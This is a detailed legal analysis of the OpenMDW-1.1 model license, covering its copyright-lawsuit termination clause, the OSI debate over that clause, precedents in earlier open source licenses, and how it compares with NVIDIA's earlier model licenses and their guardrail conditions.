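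This is a good answer to the worry about a publisher's whole catalog, but it is less helpful with split releases, because "together" can be hard to judge. Suppose a publisher posts a model's weights in June and the same model's training code on another site in September, each with its own copy of OpenMDW-1.1. The code is plainly related to the model, but the license does not specify whether releasing them separately makes one agreement or two.

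Fontana later found a problem in the repository for Nemotron-Parse-2.0, a model that NVIDIA had published under OpenMDW-1.1 and whose output can include tables. The introductory page applied the license to the model and "its associated configuration files", and put the tokenizer under a Creative Commons license. The license file was broader, covering "all binary model files and source code files". The repository also contained a script of several hundred lines, with no notice of its own, for converting tables from LaTeX, a typesetting language, into HTML and other formats.

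Fontana concluded that the script was presumably under OpenMDW, but saw no particular connection between the script and the model. Fontana thought it unfair that someone using the script for work unrelated to AI could lose the right to use it because of a lawsuit over the model.

Sado checked the code and found that another file in the release, which processes the model's output, imports functions from the script to convert the tables. That makes the script a "related artifact" in a fairly ordinary sense, even if it is also useful elsewhere. McCoy Smith, another lawyer in the discussion, blamed any confusion on how NVIDIA had labeled its files. He noted that the GPL and Apache 2.0 also define the licensed work in general terms and leave the publisher to identify it.

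Fontana acknowledged that older licenses might have the same problem, but expected it to be worse with OpenMDW because the license deliberately covers many kinds of material and AI developers tend to publish mixed collections of files. Fontana had examined only two OpenMDW-1.1 repositories, too few to show how common the problem is, and Sado's finding weakens the second example, Nemotron-Parse-2.0. Even so, NVIDIA's two descriptions of what the license covered were inconsistent, and a user had to read the code to learn what the script was for.

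As a remedy, Fontana proposed that publishers list what they consider part of the Model Materials. Dolan called the suggestion constructive and said the foundation could probably publish guidance encouraging such lists, in a model card or a separate file, but saw no need to change the license. Sado agreed that guidance should strongly recommend the lists, and compared them to the SIL Open Font License's approach of covering files the publisher has clearly marked. When Arcee AI moved its Trinity models to OpenMDW-1.1, it named the models and included every quantized variant it releases (copies with less precise weights that take up less memory), but did not list the individual files.

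## What did version 1.1 change, and why do some lawyers object?

Under OpenMDW-1.0, users lost their license if they brought a patent lawsuit over the Model Materials. Under OpenMDW-1.1, they also lose it if they bring a copyright lawsuit. The only change, in effect, was adding the words "or copyright" to the termination clause.

The addition matters because developers train models on huge quantities of other people's writing, pictures and code, and many of the owners have sued. In *NVIDIA, l'OSI et la licence OpenMDW*, a post on the French site LinuxFr, Misc (2026) reported 172 court cases, 137 of them in the United States. Eight lawsuits were pending against NVIDIA.

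The Linux Foundation did little to publicize the change in May. Its press release (Linux Foundation, 2026) mentioned "intellectual property protections" in a subheading but did not explain that someone who sued over copyright could now lose their license. Earlier guides didn't cover the change because they described version 1.0. LF AI & Data, the foundation's AI arm, had written of a clause to discourage "aggressive patent actions", and LexBlog also described a patent clause. But Dolan's August submission of the license to the OSI plainly identified the copyright trigger as the only substantive change.

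### Where the change came from

In the submission, Dolan attributed the revision to feedback from corporate legal teams on version 1.0. A day later, Dolan said that a term in the NVIDIA Open Model License "was the inspiration behind the change". Under that term, users lose their rights if they bring copyright or patent litigation claiming that the model infringes.

NVIDIA announced its move to OpenMDW on the day the Linux Foundation released a version with a protection modeled on NVIDIA's own license. Whether or not NVIDIA's lawyers were among those who gave feedback, the company could adopt the new license without giving up its defense against copyright suits by users.

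Dolan also argued that the copyright trigger is part of what makes a fully permissive release viable while publishers face so many claims. That is probably too strong as a general statement, because IBM and ByteDance released models under version 1.0, which had no such trigger, and most publishers of open models use MIT or Apache 2.0, which also lack one. It may well be true of companies whose lawyers insist on the protection.

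### How the clause works

The clause has a trigger, an exception and a consequence.

The trigger is a lawsuit claiming that the Model Materials infringe a patent or copyright. The defendant can be anyone, so suing a hospital for running the model has the same effect as suing the publisher. Sending a letter demanding that the publisher fix a problem does not count, nor does negotiating or suing under another area of law, such as privacy or defamation.

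Chestek, the open source lawyer, asked why the trigger covers only patent and copyright claims when the license also grants database and trade secret rights. Dolan answered that the drafters based the trigger on the claims publishers can realistically expect, and that trade secret and database claims fit poorly. Chestek was not convinced, and argued that if people should not use a product while suing over it, any lawsuit should count, including one for an injury.

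The exception protects users who sue in response to "a corresponding lawsuit first brought against" them.

A user who files such a lawsuit immediately loses all rights under the agreement, including the rights to code and documentation, with no notice period in which to drop the case. But the clause does not block the lawsuit or reduce the damages a court can award. The user can presumably also keep anything made earlier with the model, because the agreement does not restrict outputs.

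The clause does not provide for restoring the license after the lawsuit ends. Dolan says the user gives up the license "while" the lawsuit continues, which suggests a temporary loss, but the clause itself ends the rights. A former plaintiff might be able to download the model again and accept a new agreement, since the license is open to everyone and Dolan treats each delivery of materials as a separate agreement. No court has considered this reading.

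### Who would lose their license?

Take the Paris company's translation model again, released under OpenMDW-1.1 with its code, manual and training data.

If a novelist who has never used the model sues the company, claiming that the weights contain copies of her books, the clause has no effect because she has no license to lose. Dolan confirmed that the clause does not affect plaintiffs who are not using the materials.

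Suppose a programmer uses the model in a travel app and sues the company distributing it, claiming that the weights copy the programmer's code. This is the main kind of case the clause covers. The programmer loses the license to the weights and everything else in the release, but can still seek damages and ask the court to stop the company from distributing the model.

The outcome is less clear if the programmer complains only about training. The company copied the code onto its own computers before it had a model to release. A programmer who sues only over that copying is arguably not claiming that the *Model Materials* infringe, and so might keep the license, though this too is only a reading of the text. In practice the programmer would probably also want the court to stop distribution of the model, which would normally require claiming that the model itself infringes. The distinction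 also disappears if the released training data includes the programmer's code, because the data is then part of the Model Materials.

The programmer might instead sue over a single output, such as forty lines the model produced that closely match the programmer's own and that someone has put in a product. Dolan says a claim about an output does not trigger the clause unless it also asserts that the Model Materials infringe. Dolan compares this to using the image editor GIMP to copy a protected picture, which would not make GIMP an infringing work.

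The comparison works well for a lawsuit against the person who used the forty lines, but less well for one against the publisher, whose lawyers might point out that the clause covers claims that the materials "directly or indirectly" infringe. A plaintiff who argues that the publisher is liable for distributing a model that reproduces code on request may be making that kind of claim. In the first reply to Dolan's submission, Fontana, the Red Hat lawyer, had raised a similar example of an open source developer who recognizes their own work in a model's output. Whether such a developer would lose the license depends heavily on how their lawyer words the complaint.

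Next, the Paris company sues the Toronto company that summarizes leases, claiming that its software infringes a Paris company patent. The Toronto company responds with a lawsuit claiming that the translation model, which it also uses, infringes one of its own patents. The exception should protect the Toronto company. If its response were a copyright claim, though, the two sides could argue over whether the lawsuits were "corresponding", a word the license does not define. OpenMDW still protects users more than the Open Software License 3.0, under which even a counterclaim ends the user's rights. The exception also largely addresses developer Rob Landley's warning to the OSI list that a user cannot countersue under copyright termination.

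The hardest case involves the independent developer whose MIT-licensed text-cleaning tool the Paris company included in its release. Suppose the company removed the developer's copyright notice, which the MIT license does not allow, and the developer uses the translation model. Chestek asked what would happen if this developer sued, and Dolan agreed that the clause would apply. The developer would lose the license to the model but still own the tool.

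The result might be different if the company had kept the notice but broken the MIT license in some other way. On Dolan's reading, an unchanged tool labeled as MIT-licensed is probably not part of the Model Materials, so the clause would not cover a lawsuit about the tool alone. A publisher that labels other people's code properly may therefore get less protection from the clause than one that presents everything as its own. Neither Dolan nor Chestek discussed this consequence.

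Dolan rejected an exception for people enforcing their rights in good faith. Every plaintiff claims to be doing that, and the text of a license can't establish whether the claim is true. An exception for lawsuits over a missing notice or a breach of another open source license would be easier to write, because a judge could apply it without examining motives.

### Does joining a class action count?

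The clause applies even to those who only "voluntarily participate" in a lawsuit. Landley gave the example of the copyright settlement between Anthropic and about 300,000 authors. If Claude had been under this license, an author whose day job required Claude could have lost that job, or caused trouble for the employer, by joining the case.

No source gives a definite answer to this, so this is a reading of the text. In a typical American class action for damages, everyone who fits the class description is a member unless they opt out, so an author who throws away the notice has not really chosen to take part. Authors who serve as named plaintiffs and instruct the lawyers clearly participate. An author who fills in a form to collect a share of the settlement is somewhere in between, and a cautious one might worry.

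Landley's fear for the employer seems less justified. The license ends for "you", meaning whoever exercises the rights. If a publishing house runs a model on its own servers, it is the obvious licensee, and an employee's private lawsuit is not the company's. A freelance writer who runs the model at home and files such a lawsuit is both the licensee and the plaintiff.

John Colagioia worried that "participate" could include jurors, witnesses and the defense. But jurors do not volunteer, and defendants do not assert that the materials infringe. An expert who agrees to testify for the plaintiff is a more plausible example. Chestek found Colagioia's point interesting and compared the wording with that of other licenses. Apache 2.0 and the Eclipse license use "institutes" litigation, and the Mozilla license and GPLv3 use "initiate", both of which are easier to apply than "participate".

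Fontana found the same phrase in Microsoft's promises, made around 2006 and 2007, not to assert certain patents, and in a 2011 agreement for web specifications. Fontana doubted that anyone had meant it to cover jurors, but was "not entirely sure" what it did cover. The question rarely matters in patent disputes, because the plaintiffs are usually companies that decided to sue. But copyright class actions include large numbers of people who may never have spoken to a lawyer, and version 1.1 applied the phrase to them without explaining it.

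The clause may also make evidence harder to collect. Kevin P. Fleming, who is not a lawyer, pointed out that a plaintiff can inspect a program's source code for copied passages but has to run a model to find out what it reproduces. Once the lawsuit begins, the plaintiff no longer has a license to run the model. Fleming thought the same would apply to the plaintiff's lawyers and experts, so a plaintiff would have to gather all the evidence before filing.

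This practical concern is fair, though perhaps exaggerated. Courts can order a defendant to provide access to evidence, and a plaintiff could test a copy hosted by another company. It is also uncertain whether running the weights requires a license at all, as discussed below. Someone thinking of suing would still be wise to save the test results before filing.

### What earlier licenses did

Dolan's main historical argument is that open source licenses have often taken away copyright permissions from people who sue, but almost always in response to patent lawsuits.

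The table compares OpenMDW with the main licenses Dolan cited, using Dolan's descriptions and the clauses quoted in the OSI discussion. CDDL is the Common Development and Distribution License, OSL is the Open Software License, and OCLC-2.0 is a research license from a library organization.

| License | Lawsuit that triggers termination | What the person who sues loses |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Patent suit over the work, against anyone | Patent license for the work |
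| Mozilla (MPL) 1.1 | Patent claim against a participant in the project | That participant's patent and copyright grants, after 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem |
| Mozilla (MPL) 2.0 | Patent suit over the software, against anyone | Patent and copyright grants |
| CDDL 1.0 | Patent claim over a participant's software | Patent and copyright grants from that participant, the initial developer and all contributors |
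| OSL 3.0 | Patent action over the work, against the licensor or any licensee | The whole license |
| OCLC-2.0 | Any intellectual property action over the program, against a contributor | The license from that contributor |
| OpenMDW-1.0 | Patent suit over the Model Materials, against anyone | The whole license |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Patent or copyright suit over the Model Materials, against anyone | The whole license |

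GPLv3 works differently but can have a similar result. It forbids users from starting a patent lawsuit over the program, and a user who breaks that rule can lose both copyright and patent permissions. Fontana confirmed this from the notes accompanying a 2007 draft. But the license is unclear on whether a copyright lawsuit could also break its rules.

Under MPL 2.0, people who bring patent suits over the software can lose their copyright permissions as well as their patent license. Luis Villa, speaking for the people who prepared MPL 2.0, explained that losing a patent license is "often such a toothless remedy". If the project holds no patents, the plaintiff loses nothing. Villa recalled that a major software company that often brought patent suits said it would never ship MPL 2.0 software because of the clause. The drafters considered that a success.

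David Rudin, who contributed to OpenMDW-1.0, added that two agreements for technical specifications also end the copyright license of someone who sues. He argued that a document granting several kinds of rights in the same material is a single bargain, and that people should not be able to attack part of it while keeping the rest. He acknowledged that nobody had submitted those agreements to the OSI.

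OpenMDW-1.1's clause is also narrower than some older ones, because it applies only to patent claims about the Model Materials. The IBM Public License and the Common Public License, both OSI-approved, could penalize people for patent claims that had nothing to do with the licensed software. Critics objected, and later drafters generally confined their clauses to claims about the licensed work. Facebook used a similarly broad patent clause in the 2010s and drew the same criticism.

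These examples support Dolan on the severity of the penalty, but they offer little support on copyright claims. On August 19, Simon Phipps wrote that there was still no evidence of an OSI-approved license under which a copyright claim ended anyone's rights. Dolan cited OCLC-2.0 the next day, while admitting to being unfamiliar with it and not having searched the OSI's whole list. Dolan later also mentioned the more recent Cryptographic Autonomy License, and Fontana replied that it was another license with a patent trigger.

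OCLC-2.0 is a precedent, though an obscure one. Its clause applies only to legal action against a contributor, and the plaintiff loses only the license from that contributor, whereas under OpenMDW-1.1 a user who sues another user can lose everything the publisher provided. The OCLC clause is broader in other respects, because it covers every kind of intellectual property claim and has no clear exception for users who are defending themselves.

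Josh Berkus thought that ten years ago, before the controversy over language models, the OSI list would have approved a copyright trigger with little argument. Fontana, who was on the OSI board around then, was sure that such a license from an unknown author would have met with hostility.

### Should copyright suits be treated like patent suits?

Dolan defends the new trigger by arguing that people should not use a work under a license while telling a court that the work is unlawful. For software in 2004, when Apache 2.0 appeared, that would realistically have been a patent claim. A model's publisher is more likely to face a copyright claim, so a clause limited to patents would not protect against the most likely kind of claim, as Apache's did.

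Dolan relies on the example of SCO, a software company that claimed the Linux kernel infringed its rights. SCO kept distributing the kernel while offering to sell licenses to Linux users. Dolan, who worked at IBM during the litigation, considers that position incoherent. Dolan thinks OpenMDW-1.1 would not stop another company from suing as SCO did, but would end that company's license to the work it sued over.

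McCoy Smith, another lawyer in the discussion, also saw no obvious reason to treat patents and copyrights differently. Smith summarized the existing bargain over patents as "you can sue, or you can continue to use the license, but not both." Being sued interferes with a publisher's freedom whether the claim concerns a patent, a copyright or an injury. Smith suspected that people objected to the copyright trigger mainly because they believed AI models were full of infringing material and lawsuits over them deserved to succeed.

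Chestek answered that a company can infringe a patent by accident, but can infringe a copyright only by copying something, whether or not it thought the copying was lawful. A developer who has done nothing wrong is then penalized for challenging something the publisher chose to do. Chestek argued that a publisher that believes its copying was lawful should be willing to defend it in court.

This is the best argument against the clause, although Chestek sometimes overstated it. Chestek wrote, inaccurately, that the license gives publishers "blanket immunity" and that a wronged developer "has to give up a claim". The developer can sue for deliberate infringement with every remedy intact, as Dolan replied, but has to give up using the model.

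Dolan went further and argued that this takes away nothing a wronged developer wants, because other models are available and nobody would choose to build on one that had copied their work. That argument is less persuasive for the Toronto company, which would have spent months training its model and testing it on leases, than for someone who tried the model over a weekend. It also holds only if the plaintiff objects to the whole model. The owner of the text-cleaning tool might be happy with the translation model and only want the missing notice put back.

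The SCO comparison has a similar weakness. SCO was attacking Linux while trying to make money from it, whereas the tool's owner would be asking the Paris company to follow the MIT license. Landley, who helped defend Linux in that dispute, rejected the comparison for another reason. Patents take money and planning to obtain, and the United States grants fewer than 200,000 a year by the figures Landley cited, while almost everyone who has written anything owns a copyright. A patent clause therefore deters a fairly small group, mostly companies, but a copyright clause could apply to any user.

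Landley also recalled the lawsuits that the developers of BusyBox, a set of small Linux programs, brought against companies that broke the GPL. Landley feared that if the GPL had contained a copyright trigger, the defendants could have claimed that the BusyBox developers had lost their own right to use other people's contributions. OpenMDW's wording probably doesn't cover such lawsuits, because someone who sues a company for distributing OpenMDW code without the required notices is objecting to what the company did with the Model Materials, not claiming that the materials infringe copyright. The drafters could have made this explicit.

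Another dispute concerns whom the clause protects. Misc argues that the open source community accepted patent clauses because they protected groups with little money, such as the GNOME Foundation, from companies that could afford to buy patents and sue. The copyright clause mostly protects companies like NVIDIA, and the people suing may be individual authors who have joined together. Misc's manager disagreed, arguing that it is reasonable to take back something you gave away for free if the recipient sues you.

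Misc is right about the difference in resources, but also noted that most of the AI cases appeared to be between companies. A large newspaper group that uses a Nemotron model and sues NVIDIA does not need much sympathy. Stefano Maffulli, who supported Dolan, saw the opposite imbalance and worried that even very small copyright holders could stop or slow the release of open-weight models.

Chestek also objected to the clause's timing. By Chestek's count at the end of August 2026, a German court had held that training infringed copyright, a British court had not reached the question, and two American courts had found fair use, one of them reluctantly. All were first-instance decisions. If higher courts decide that developers need permission to train on copyrighted works, the clause will penalize people for bringing largely correct claims. Chestek therefore suggested that the OSI consider version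 1.0 and put off the copyright trigger until the law was clearer.

Dolan's position doesn't depend on the outcome of those cases. The license doesn't address whether training is lawful, and a publisher that loses in court will probably have to stop distributing the model to anyone. But the clause takes effect when someone files a lawsuit, possibly years before a judge decides the case, and the plaintiff can't use the model in the meantime.

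### Why does the user lose the code too?

Fontana originally objected that someone who sues over a model's weights also loses the right to use the Python code that came with them, even if nobody disputes who wrote the code. Fontana suggested that this might conflict with the OSI's rule against restricting other software. That argument depends on whether the code is separate from the model.

Carlo Piana, an Italian lawyer, argued more generally that retaliation "must be proportionate" and should not come close to a general waiver of a person's rights against the publisher. Piana asked whether termination could apply only to the thing in dispute, an idea similar to one Fontana had considered. A claim that the software infringes would then end the license to the software and the model it supports, but not the license to the documentation, the training material or unrelated programs. This change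 would not settle whether copyright lawsuits should end a license at all, but it would greatly reduce the damage from termination.

Dolan had already rejected a version of this idea in which a plaintiff would lose only the weights. Dolan argued that the architecture, configuration files and tokenizer have "little use apart from" the weights, and that lawyers would word their complaints to attack whichever component their client needed least. And no earlier license divided the penalty by component within a single work.

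The point about lawyers is sensible. The claim that the other files have little use of their own is harder to reconcile with Dolan's remark, eight days later, that developers can reuse a release's code without its weights. Some files, like the configuration of a particular network, are of little use elsewhere, but a good data-cleaning script may be useful for years. Piana's proposal would handle both reasonably well, because a claim about the weights could end the license to the files that only make sense with them without affecting the license to the script. The proposal would make a short license longer, and people would certainly argue about which files only make sense with the weights.

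### What if weights carry no copyright?

A user who loses the license returns, in Dolan's words, to "the position they would be in absent the license." If a weights file contains no copyrightable works, as Dolan told TechTarget, and no other right covers it, the Toronto company could sue the publisher and keep using the weights.

The license might still bind the company as a contract, but it doesn't require the company to delete the model or stop running it after termination. The termination clause only takes away permissions, which has no effect if the company never needed them, much as losing a patent license means little when the project has no patents.

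The company would lose more elsewhere in the release:

- Code and documentation. Copyright normally covers these, so the company would need permission to distribute them or to publish a modified version. Merely running the code is less of a problem in the United States. Smith thought it was probably not something a publisher could sue over under copyright, although Landley pointed out that a computer copies a program into memory to run it.
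- Patents. If the publisher has a patent on a technique that the model uses, the company would lose its license to that patent and could face a lawsuit for running the model. It might not even know about the patent.
- Database rights. A European user might lose permission to copy large parts of the training data, and perhaps the weights.

Dolan wants to stop people from suing over a model while still using it, but on Dolan's view of copyright, the clause may not stop anyone from using the weights. It has more effect on the accompanying code, which Fontana and Piana think a plaintiff should be able to keep.

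A company could not safely rely on any of this, because no court has ruled on whether weights are protected and the publisher may have patents. Its lawyer would probably advise it to switch to another model before suing. Switching might take an afternoon if the company uses the model as released, but if it has built a product on the model, the cost of switching could be enough to deter it from suing.

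## What terms did NVIDIA's models carry before, and what changes for their users?

Users of NVIDIA's models already faced the copyright trigger, because every version of NVIDIA's Open Model License since June 2024 has ended the license of anyone who brings such a lawsuit. OpenMDW-1.1 mostly changes other conditions, and the benefit to users depends on which NVIDIA license the model would otherwise have had. The Open Model License required users to keep safety guardrails in place and follow NVIDIA's acceptable use terms. NVIDIA had already dropped both conditions from a newer license for its Nemotron models. For those models, the main benefit is that users no longer have to cover NVIDIA's losses if someone sues the company over what the users did.

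### The versions of NVIDIA's licenses

NVIDIA's model licenses from 2023 were much stricter. *NVIDIA Prismer License*, a March review by the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), explained that the license for one research model limited outsiders to noncommercial use and gave them no chance to fix a violation before losing the license. In November, NVIDIA (2023) barred users of its AI Foundation Models from using the models or their outputs to improve anyone else's large language model.

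The Open Model License, which NVIDIA introduced with the language model Nemotron-4 340B, dropped that ban. Its terms then changed several times:

- June 14, 2024: NVIDIA (2024) allowed commercial use and claimed no ownership of outputs. The text prohibited illegal uses but had no condition about guardrails.
- January 6, 2025: The version that NVIDIA (2025) attached to Cosmos 1.0 ended the license of anyone who disabled a safety guardrail. It also required people who built on Cosmos to display the words "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos".
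- April 28, 2025: NVIDIA kept the guardrail condition and included a new paragraph about other people's code.
- September 23, 2025: The version on the page for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B* (2025) let users remove a guardrail if they put a similar one in its place.
- October 24, 2025: NVIDIA (2025) kept that exception. This is the version in the table below.

NVIDIA (2025) issued a separate license, the NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License, on December 15, 2025, the day it launched Nemotron 3 Nano. Much of the wording comes from Apache 2.0, including a reference to an appendix that NVIDIA's text does not have. The license drops the earlier conditions about guardrails and acceptable use, along with NVIDIA's power to update the terms.

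A third license, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, followed on April 2, 2026. It uses the same terms as the Nemotron license under a more general name (NVIDIA, 2026). That name is almost identical to the full title of the older license, the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement, so a user who mixes them up could easily follow the wrong rules on guardrails.

NVIDIA has also improved a model's terms after release. Nemotron 3 Super came out in March 2026 under the October 2025 license, according to VentureBeat's *Nvidia's new open weights Nemotron 3 Super*. NVIDIA later moved it to the Nemotron license. In *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, a post on a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, __JockY__ welcomed the end of what they called "rug-pull clauses", terms that could suddenly take a model away from people who depend on it.

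### NVIDIA's licenses compared with OpenMDW-1.1

| | NVIDIA Open Model License (October 24, 2025) | NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License (December 15, 2025) | OpenMDW-1.1 (May 28, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Attribution when redistributing | License text and a fixed credit line; "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" for Cosmos | License text and existing notices; a fixed credit line if the release has a NOTICE file | License text and applicable notices |
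| Outputs | NVIDIA claims no ownership; Cosmos credit required if outputs help train a model | NVIDIA claims no ownership | No restrictions or obligations |
| Lawsuits that end the license | Patent or copyright claim over the model or a version derived from it, including a counterclaim | Patent or copyright claim over the model or an output, including a counterclaim | Patent or copyright claim over the Model Materials, except in response to a corresponding lawsuit |
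| Safety guardrails | Removing one without a substantially similar replacement ends the license | No condition | No condition |
| Acceptable use | Use must be consistent with NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI terms | No separate policy | No condition |
| Power to change the terms | NVIDIA may update them to comply with legal requirements; users must accept or stop | None stated | None stated |
| Indemnity | User covers NVIDIA against other people's claims | Same | None |
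| Governing law | Delaware law, courts in Santa Clara County, California | Same | Not specified |

Both NVIDIA licenses also require users to obey export and sanctions laws. OpenMDW-1.1 does not mention those laws, but they apply anyway.

ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of license texts, classifies the Nemotron license as "Permissive" but the Open Model License, in its entry for NVIDIA (2025), as "Proprietary Free". These categories match the table fairly well.

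### What users gain

The end of the indemnity may matter most to many businesses. Suppose the Toronto company from the earlier examples uses a model under either NVIDIA license to summarize leases, and a tenant who relies on a mistaken summary loses money and sues NVIDIA. Because the company has promised to protect NVIDIA against claims related to the company's use of the model, it may have to pay NVIDIA's legal bills and any damages, and neither license sets a limit. Under OpenMDW-1.1, the company makes no such promise, though it still has no claim against NVIDIA for its own losses. The change also helps public bodies, some of which cannot legally agree to open-ended indemnities.

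Under OpenMDW-1.1, users also no longer have to worry about NVIDIA changing the license terms, which was already true under the Nemotron license. The Open Model License is "perpetual" but also "revocable", and NVIDIA can update it at any time, though only to comply with legal and regulatory requirements. Users who don't accept the new terms must stop using the model, including any fine-tuned version. The license does not limit which country's laws count or give users time to adapt.

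The Linux Foundation, not NVIDIA, maintains the OpenMDW text, and OpenMDW-1.1 has no clause imposing later versions on existing users. It still makes sense to save a copy of the license. NVIDIA (2026) acknowledges in an August guide to Nemotron that the repository for Nemotron 3 Ultra's weights links to the OpenMDW website instead of including a license file. The linked text can change without any visible change to the repository. The repositories for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning do include the license text.

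OpenMDW-1.1's lawsuit clause is narrower than those in the NVIDIA licenses in two ways. It has an exception for users who are responding to a lawsuit, whereas under either NVIDIA license even a counterclaim ends the user's license. The Nemotron license also ends if the user sues over an output, as Dolan pointed out to the OSI. The programmer who sued over forty lines of output would lose a model under that license but, on Dolan's reading, would keep one under OpenMDW-1.1.

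OpenMDW-1.1 is broader in another respect. The lawsuit terms in NVIDIA's licenses apply only to users who "institute" a lawsuit, so an author who files a claim form in someone else's class action would probably face less risk under them than under OpenMDW-1.1.

OpenMDW-1.1 also grants patent rights expressly, a less obvious gain for users of models under the Nemotron license. The Open Model License grants rights to make, sell and import the model, which are typical terms in a patent license. The Nemotron license lists only rights that copyright covers, such as copying, adapting and distributing. Apache 2.0 has the same list but adds a separate patent grant, which NVIDIA left out. Users could argue that the Nemotron license implies a patent license because it describes the models as commercially usable, but under OpenMDW-1.1 they don't need that argument. Mitchell had noticed a similar gap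 in the 2023 research license, which penalized patent lawsuits but gave users no patent rights.

### One license for everything?

NVIDIA's own licenses already covered models, software, configuration files and documentation together. In its X post about the move, NVIDIA presented OpenMDW as a single legal framework for "models, code, documentation, and data." Data is the only one of those four that NVIDIA's own licenses did not name.

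Most of the Nemotron data has other terms. According to its guide, NVIDIA publishes the code and training recipes under Apache 2.0 and most of the data for later stages of training under a Creative Commons license that allows reuse with credit. The large text collections for the first stage, pretraining, are under the much stricter NVIDIA Data Agreement for Model Training. A company may use them only to train its own AI systems and may not pass them on. NVIDIA can end the agreement on 30 days' notice, after which the company has 14 days to delete every copy and must certify that it has done so.

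A developer who wants only the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra therefore needs to read just one short license, but retraining the model from the published materials involves at least four sets of terms, one of which NVIDIA can cancel.

The switch to OpenMDW removes a confusing clause about third-party code. From April 2025, NVIDIA claimed in the Open Model License that its terms prevailed over the open source licenses of third-party components unless those licenses required otherwise. The clause might have applied NVIDIA's conditions to the MIT-licensed text-cleaning tool, which someone else wrote. Users could still have relied on the MIT license directly, but they would have had to work that out first.

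### How the guardrail condition worked

NVIDIA released Cosmos 1.0, which generates video, with a separate four-part safety system. A language model and a list of blocked keywords screened the user's prompt. Another model looked for unsafe frames in the finished video, and a filter pixelated any face larger than 20 by 20 pixels that it detected with high confidence. In NVIDIA's example, the language model allowed the prompt "A dog is playing with a ball" and blocked "A man wearing only socks."

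Under the January 2025 license, a user who bypassed, disabled or weakened a guardrail "contained in the Model" automatically lost all rights to the model. The condition also covered encryption, authentication and "any technical limitation". Intent was irrelevant, and NVIDIA did not have to give notice or show that anyone was harmed.

Suppose a company makes artificial street scenes to train cars to recognize whether a pedestrian has seen them. If it turned off the face filter because it needed visible faces, it would have lost its license, even though the people in the videos do not exist. It would also have lost its license for replacing one of NVIDIA's filters with a better one, if it had to disable NVIDIA's first. That was awkward, because in announcing Cosmos, NVIDIA encouraged developers to improve on its guardrails. NVIDIA also warned on its page for the safety system that the system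 could classify toxic or indecent content as safe.

The September 2025 exception let users remove a guardrail if they had "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case", which solved the problem for users with better filters. For the street-scene company, the two requirements conflicted, because a filter that leaves faces visible suits its purpose but is not very similar to one that hides them. The license did not specify who would decide whether a filter qualified, or how. The company's safest option was to email NVIDIA, which offered custom licenses for Cosmos.

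The condition was even harder to apply to language models. A model's refusals of harmful requests may come from its training rather than a separate filter, and further training can accidentally weaken them. If these refusals counted as a guardrail or a technical limitation, a company that fine-tuned a model on commercial leases could have lost its license without noticing.

OpenMDW-1.1 has no such condition, so the street-scene company can switch off the filter on an OpenMDW version of Cosmos and keep its license. NVIDIA can still publish and recommend guardrails, but it gives up the power to end someone's license for removing them.

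### Should a license try to prevent misuse?

A guardrail condition could help a publisher act early. If someone strips the filters from a video model and offers it as a tool for making sexual videos of real people, the publisher can declare the license ended and ask hosting sites to remove the modified copy before a victim comes forward or a prosecutor takes an interest. Conditions can also influence companies whose lawyers read licenses carefully, even if the publisher never enforces them.

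The October 2025 license could not guarantee that a model kept its guardrails, although VentureBeat wrote that it protected NVIDIA while "ensuring that the model isn't stripped of its safety features for malicious use." A person can download the weights and remove the guardrails without telling anyone. Someone willing to commit fraud with a model is unlikely to be deterred by losing the license. If copyright does not protect the weights, NVIDIA may also have no claim against a stranger who got the modified copy from someone else. The article also described the lawsuit clause as covering suits against NVIDIA, when it covers suits against anyone.

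Lawful users bear more of the burden. The street-scene company would have to ask a lawyer what "substantially similar" means. A safety researcher who wants to know how a model behaves without its filter has to switch the filter off, which the condition prohibited.

The limited evidence on enforcement supports the same conclusion. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over responsible-use terms, and there seems to be no public example of NVIDIA ending a license over a guardrail. The condition may still have had some effect, since a company that left a filter on after reading the license would have had no reason to announce it. But it probably caused honest users more trouble than it was worth, because nobody visibly enforced it and serious offenders could ignore it.

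Losing NVIDIA's acceptable use terms matters even less. The license pointed to a short web page, NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* (2024), which encourages developers to reduce bias and tell users about a product's limitations. It prohibits only uses that break the law, such as illegal surveillance and illegal harassment, whereas a RAIL license can ban a legal use such as medical advice. The only effect of dropping NVIDIA's page is that a user who breaks the law no longer breaks the license as well.

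Some users will still have to follow use restrictions:

- Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which developers use as a guardrail for other models, is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3. NVIDIA released it under OpenMDW-1.1, but Google's Gemma terms and prohibited use policy apply too.
- NVIDIA sells ready-to-run packages of its models under the name NIM. On the page for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B*, the package has its own software license, separate from the model's. In the May 2026 version of that software license, NVIDIA (2026) requires use to be consistent with the Trustworthy AI terms. A company that downloads only the weights avoids this.

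### Why NVIDIA wanted simpler terms

NVIDIA's *What is OpenMDW and how does it help physical AI teams* (2026) gives convenience as the reason for the change, claiming that standard terms remove "administrative friction" for developers of robots and self-driving cars. This is plausible, since lawyers have to review every custom license. But NVIDIA has not published figures on how much time users spent dealing with its old licenses, or explained why it dropped the guardrail condition.

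The company has been more direct about why it makes open models at all. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, from January 2026, Catanzaro, a vice president who helps lead the Nemotron project, said that making them was "actually a business decision", not charity. Building models teaches NVIDIA what its future chips need to do well, which customers guard too closely to share fully. Open models also help more people build with AI, and NVIDIA expects to sell more as AI use grows.

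Outside observers mostly agree. Nathan Lambert, who conducted the interview, said that only a company like NVIDIA has an obvious business model for open models. It benefits if researchers keep using CUDA, its software for programming graphics chips, rather than moving to a competitor such as AMD. Catanzaro answered that NVIDIA welcomes competition but is "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community." Constellation Research's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 3 open models to enable multi-agent systems* (2025) noted that NVIDIA does not need to make money from models because it makes money from chips. By August 2026, Lambert was arguing in *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* (2026) that NVIDIA wants companies to build their own models instead of buying from Anthropic or OpenAI.

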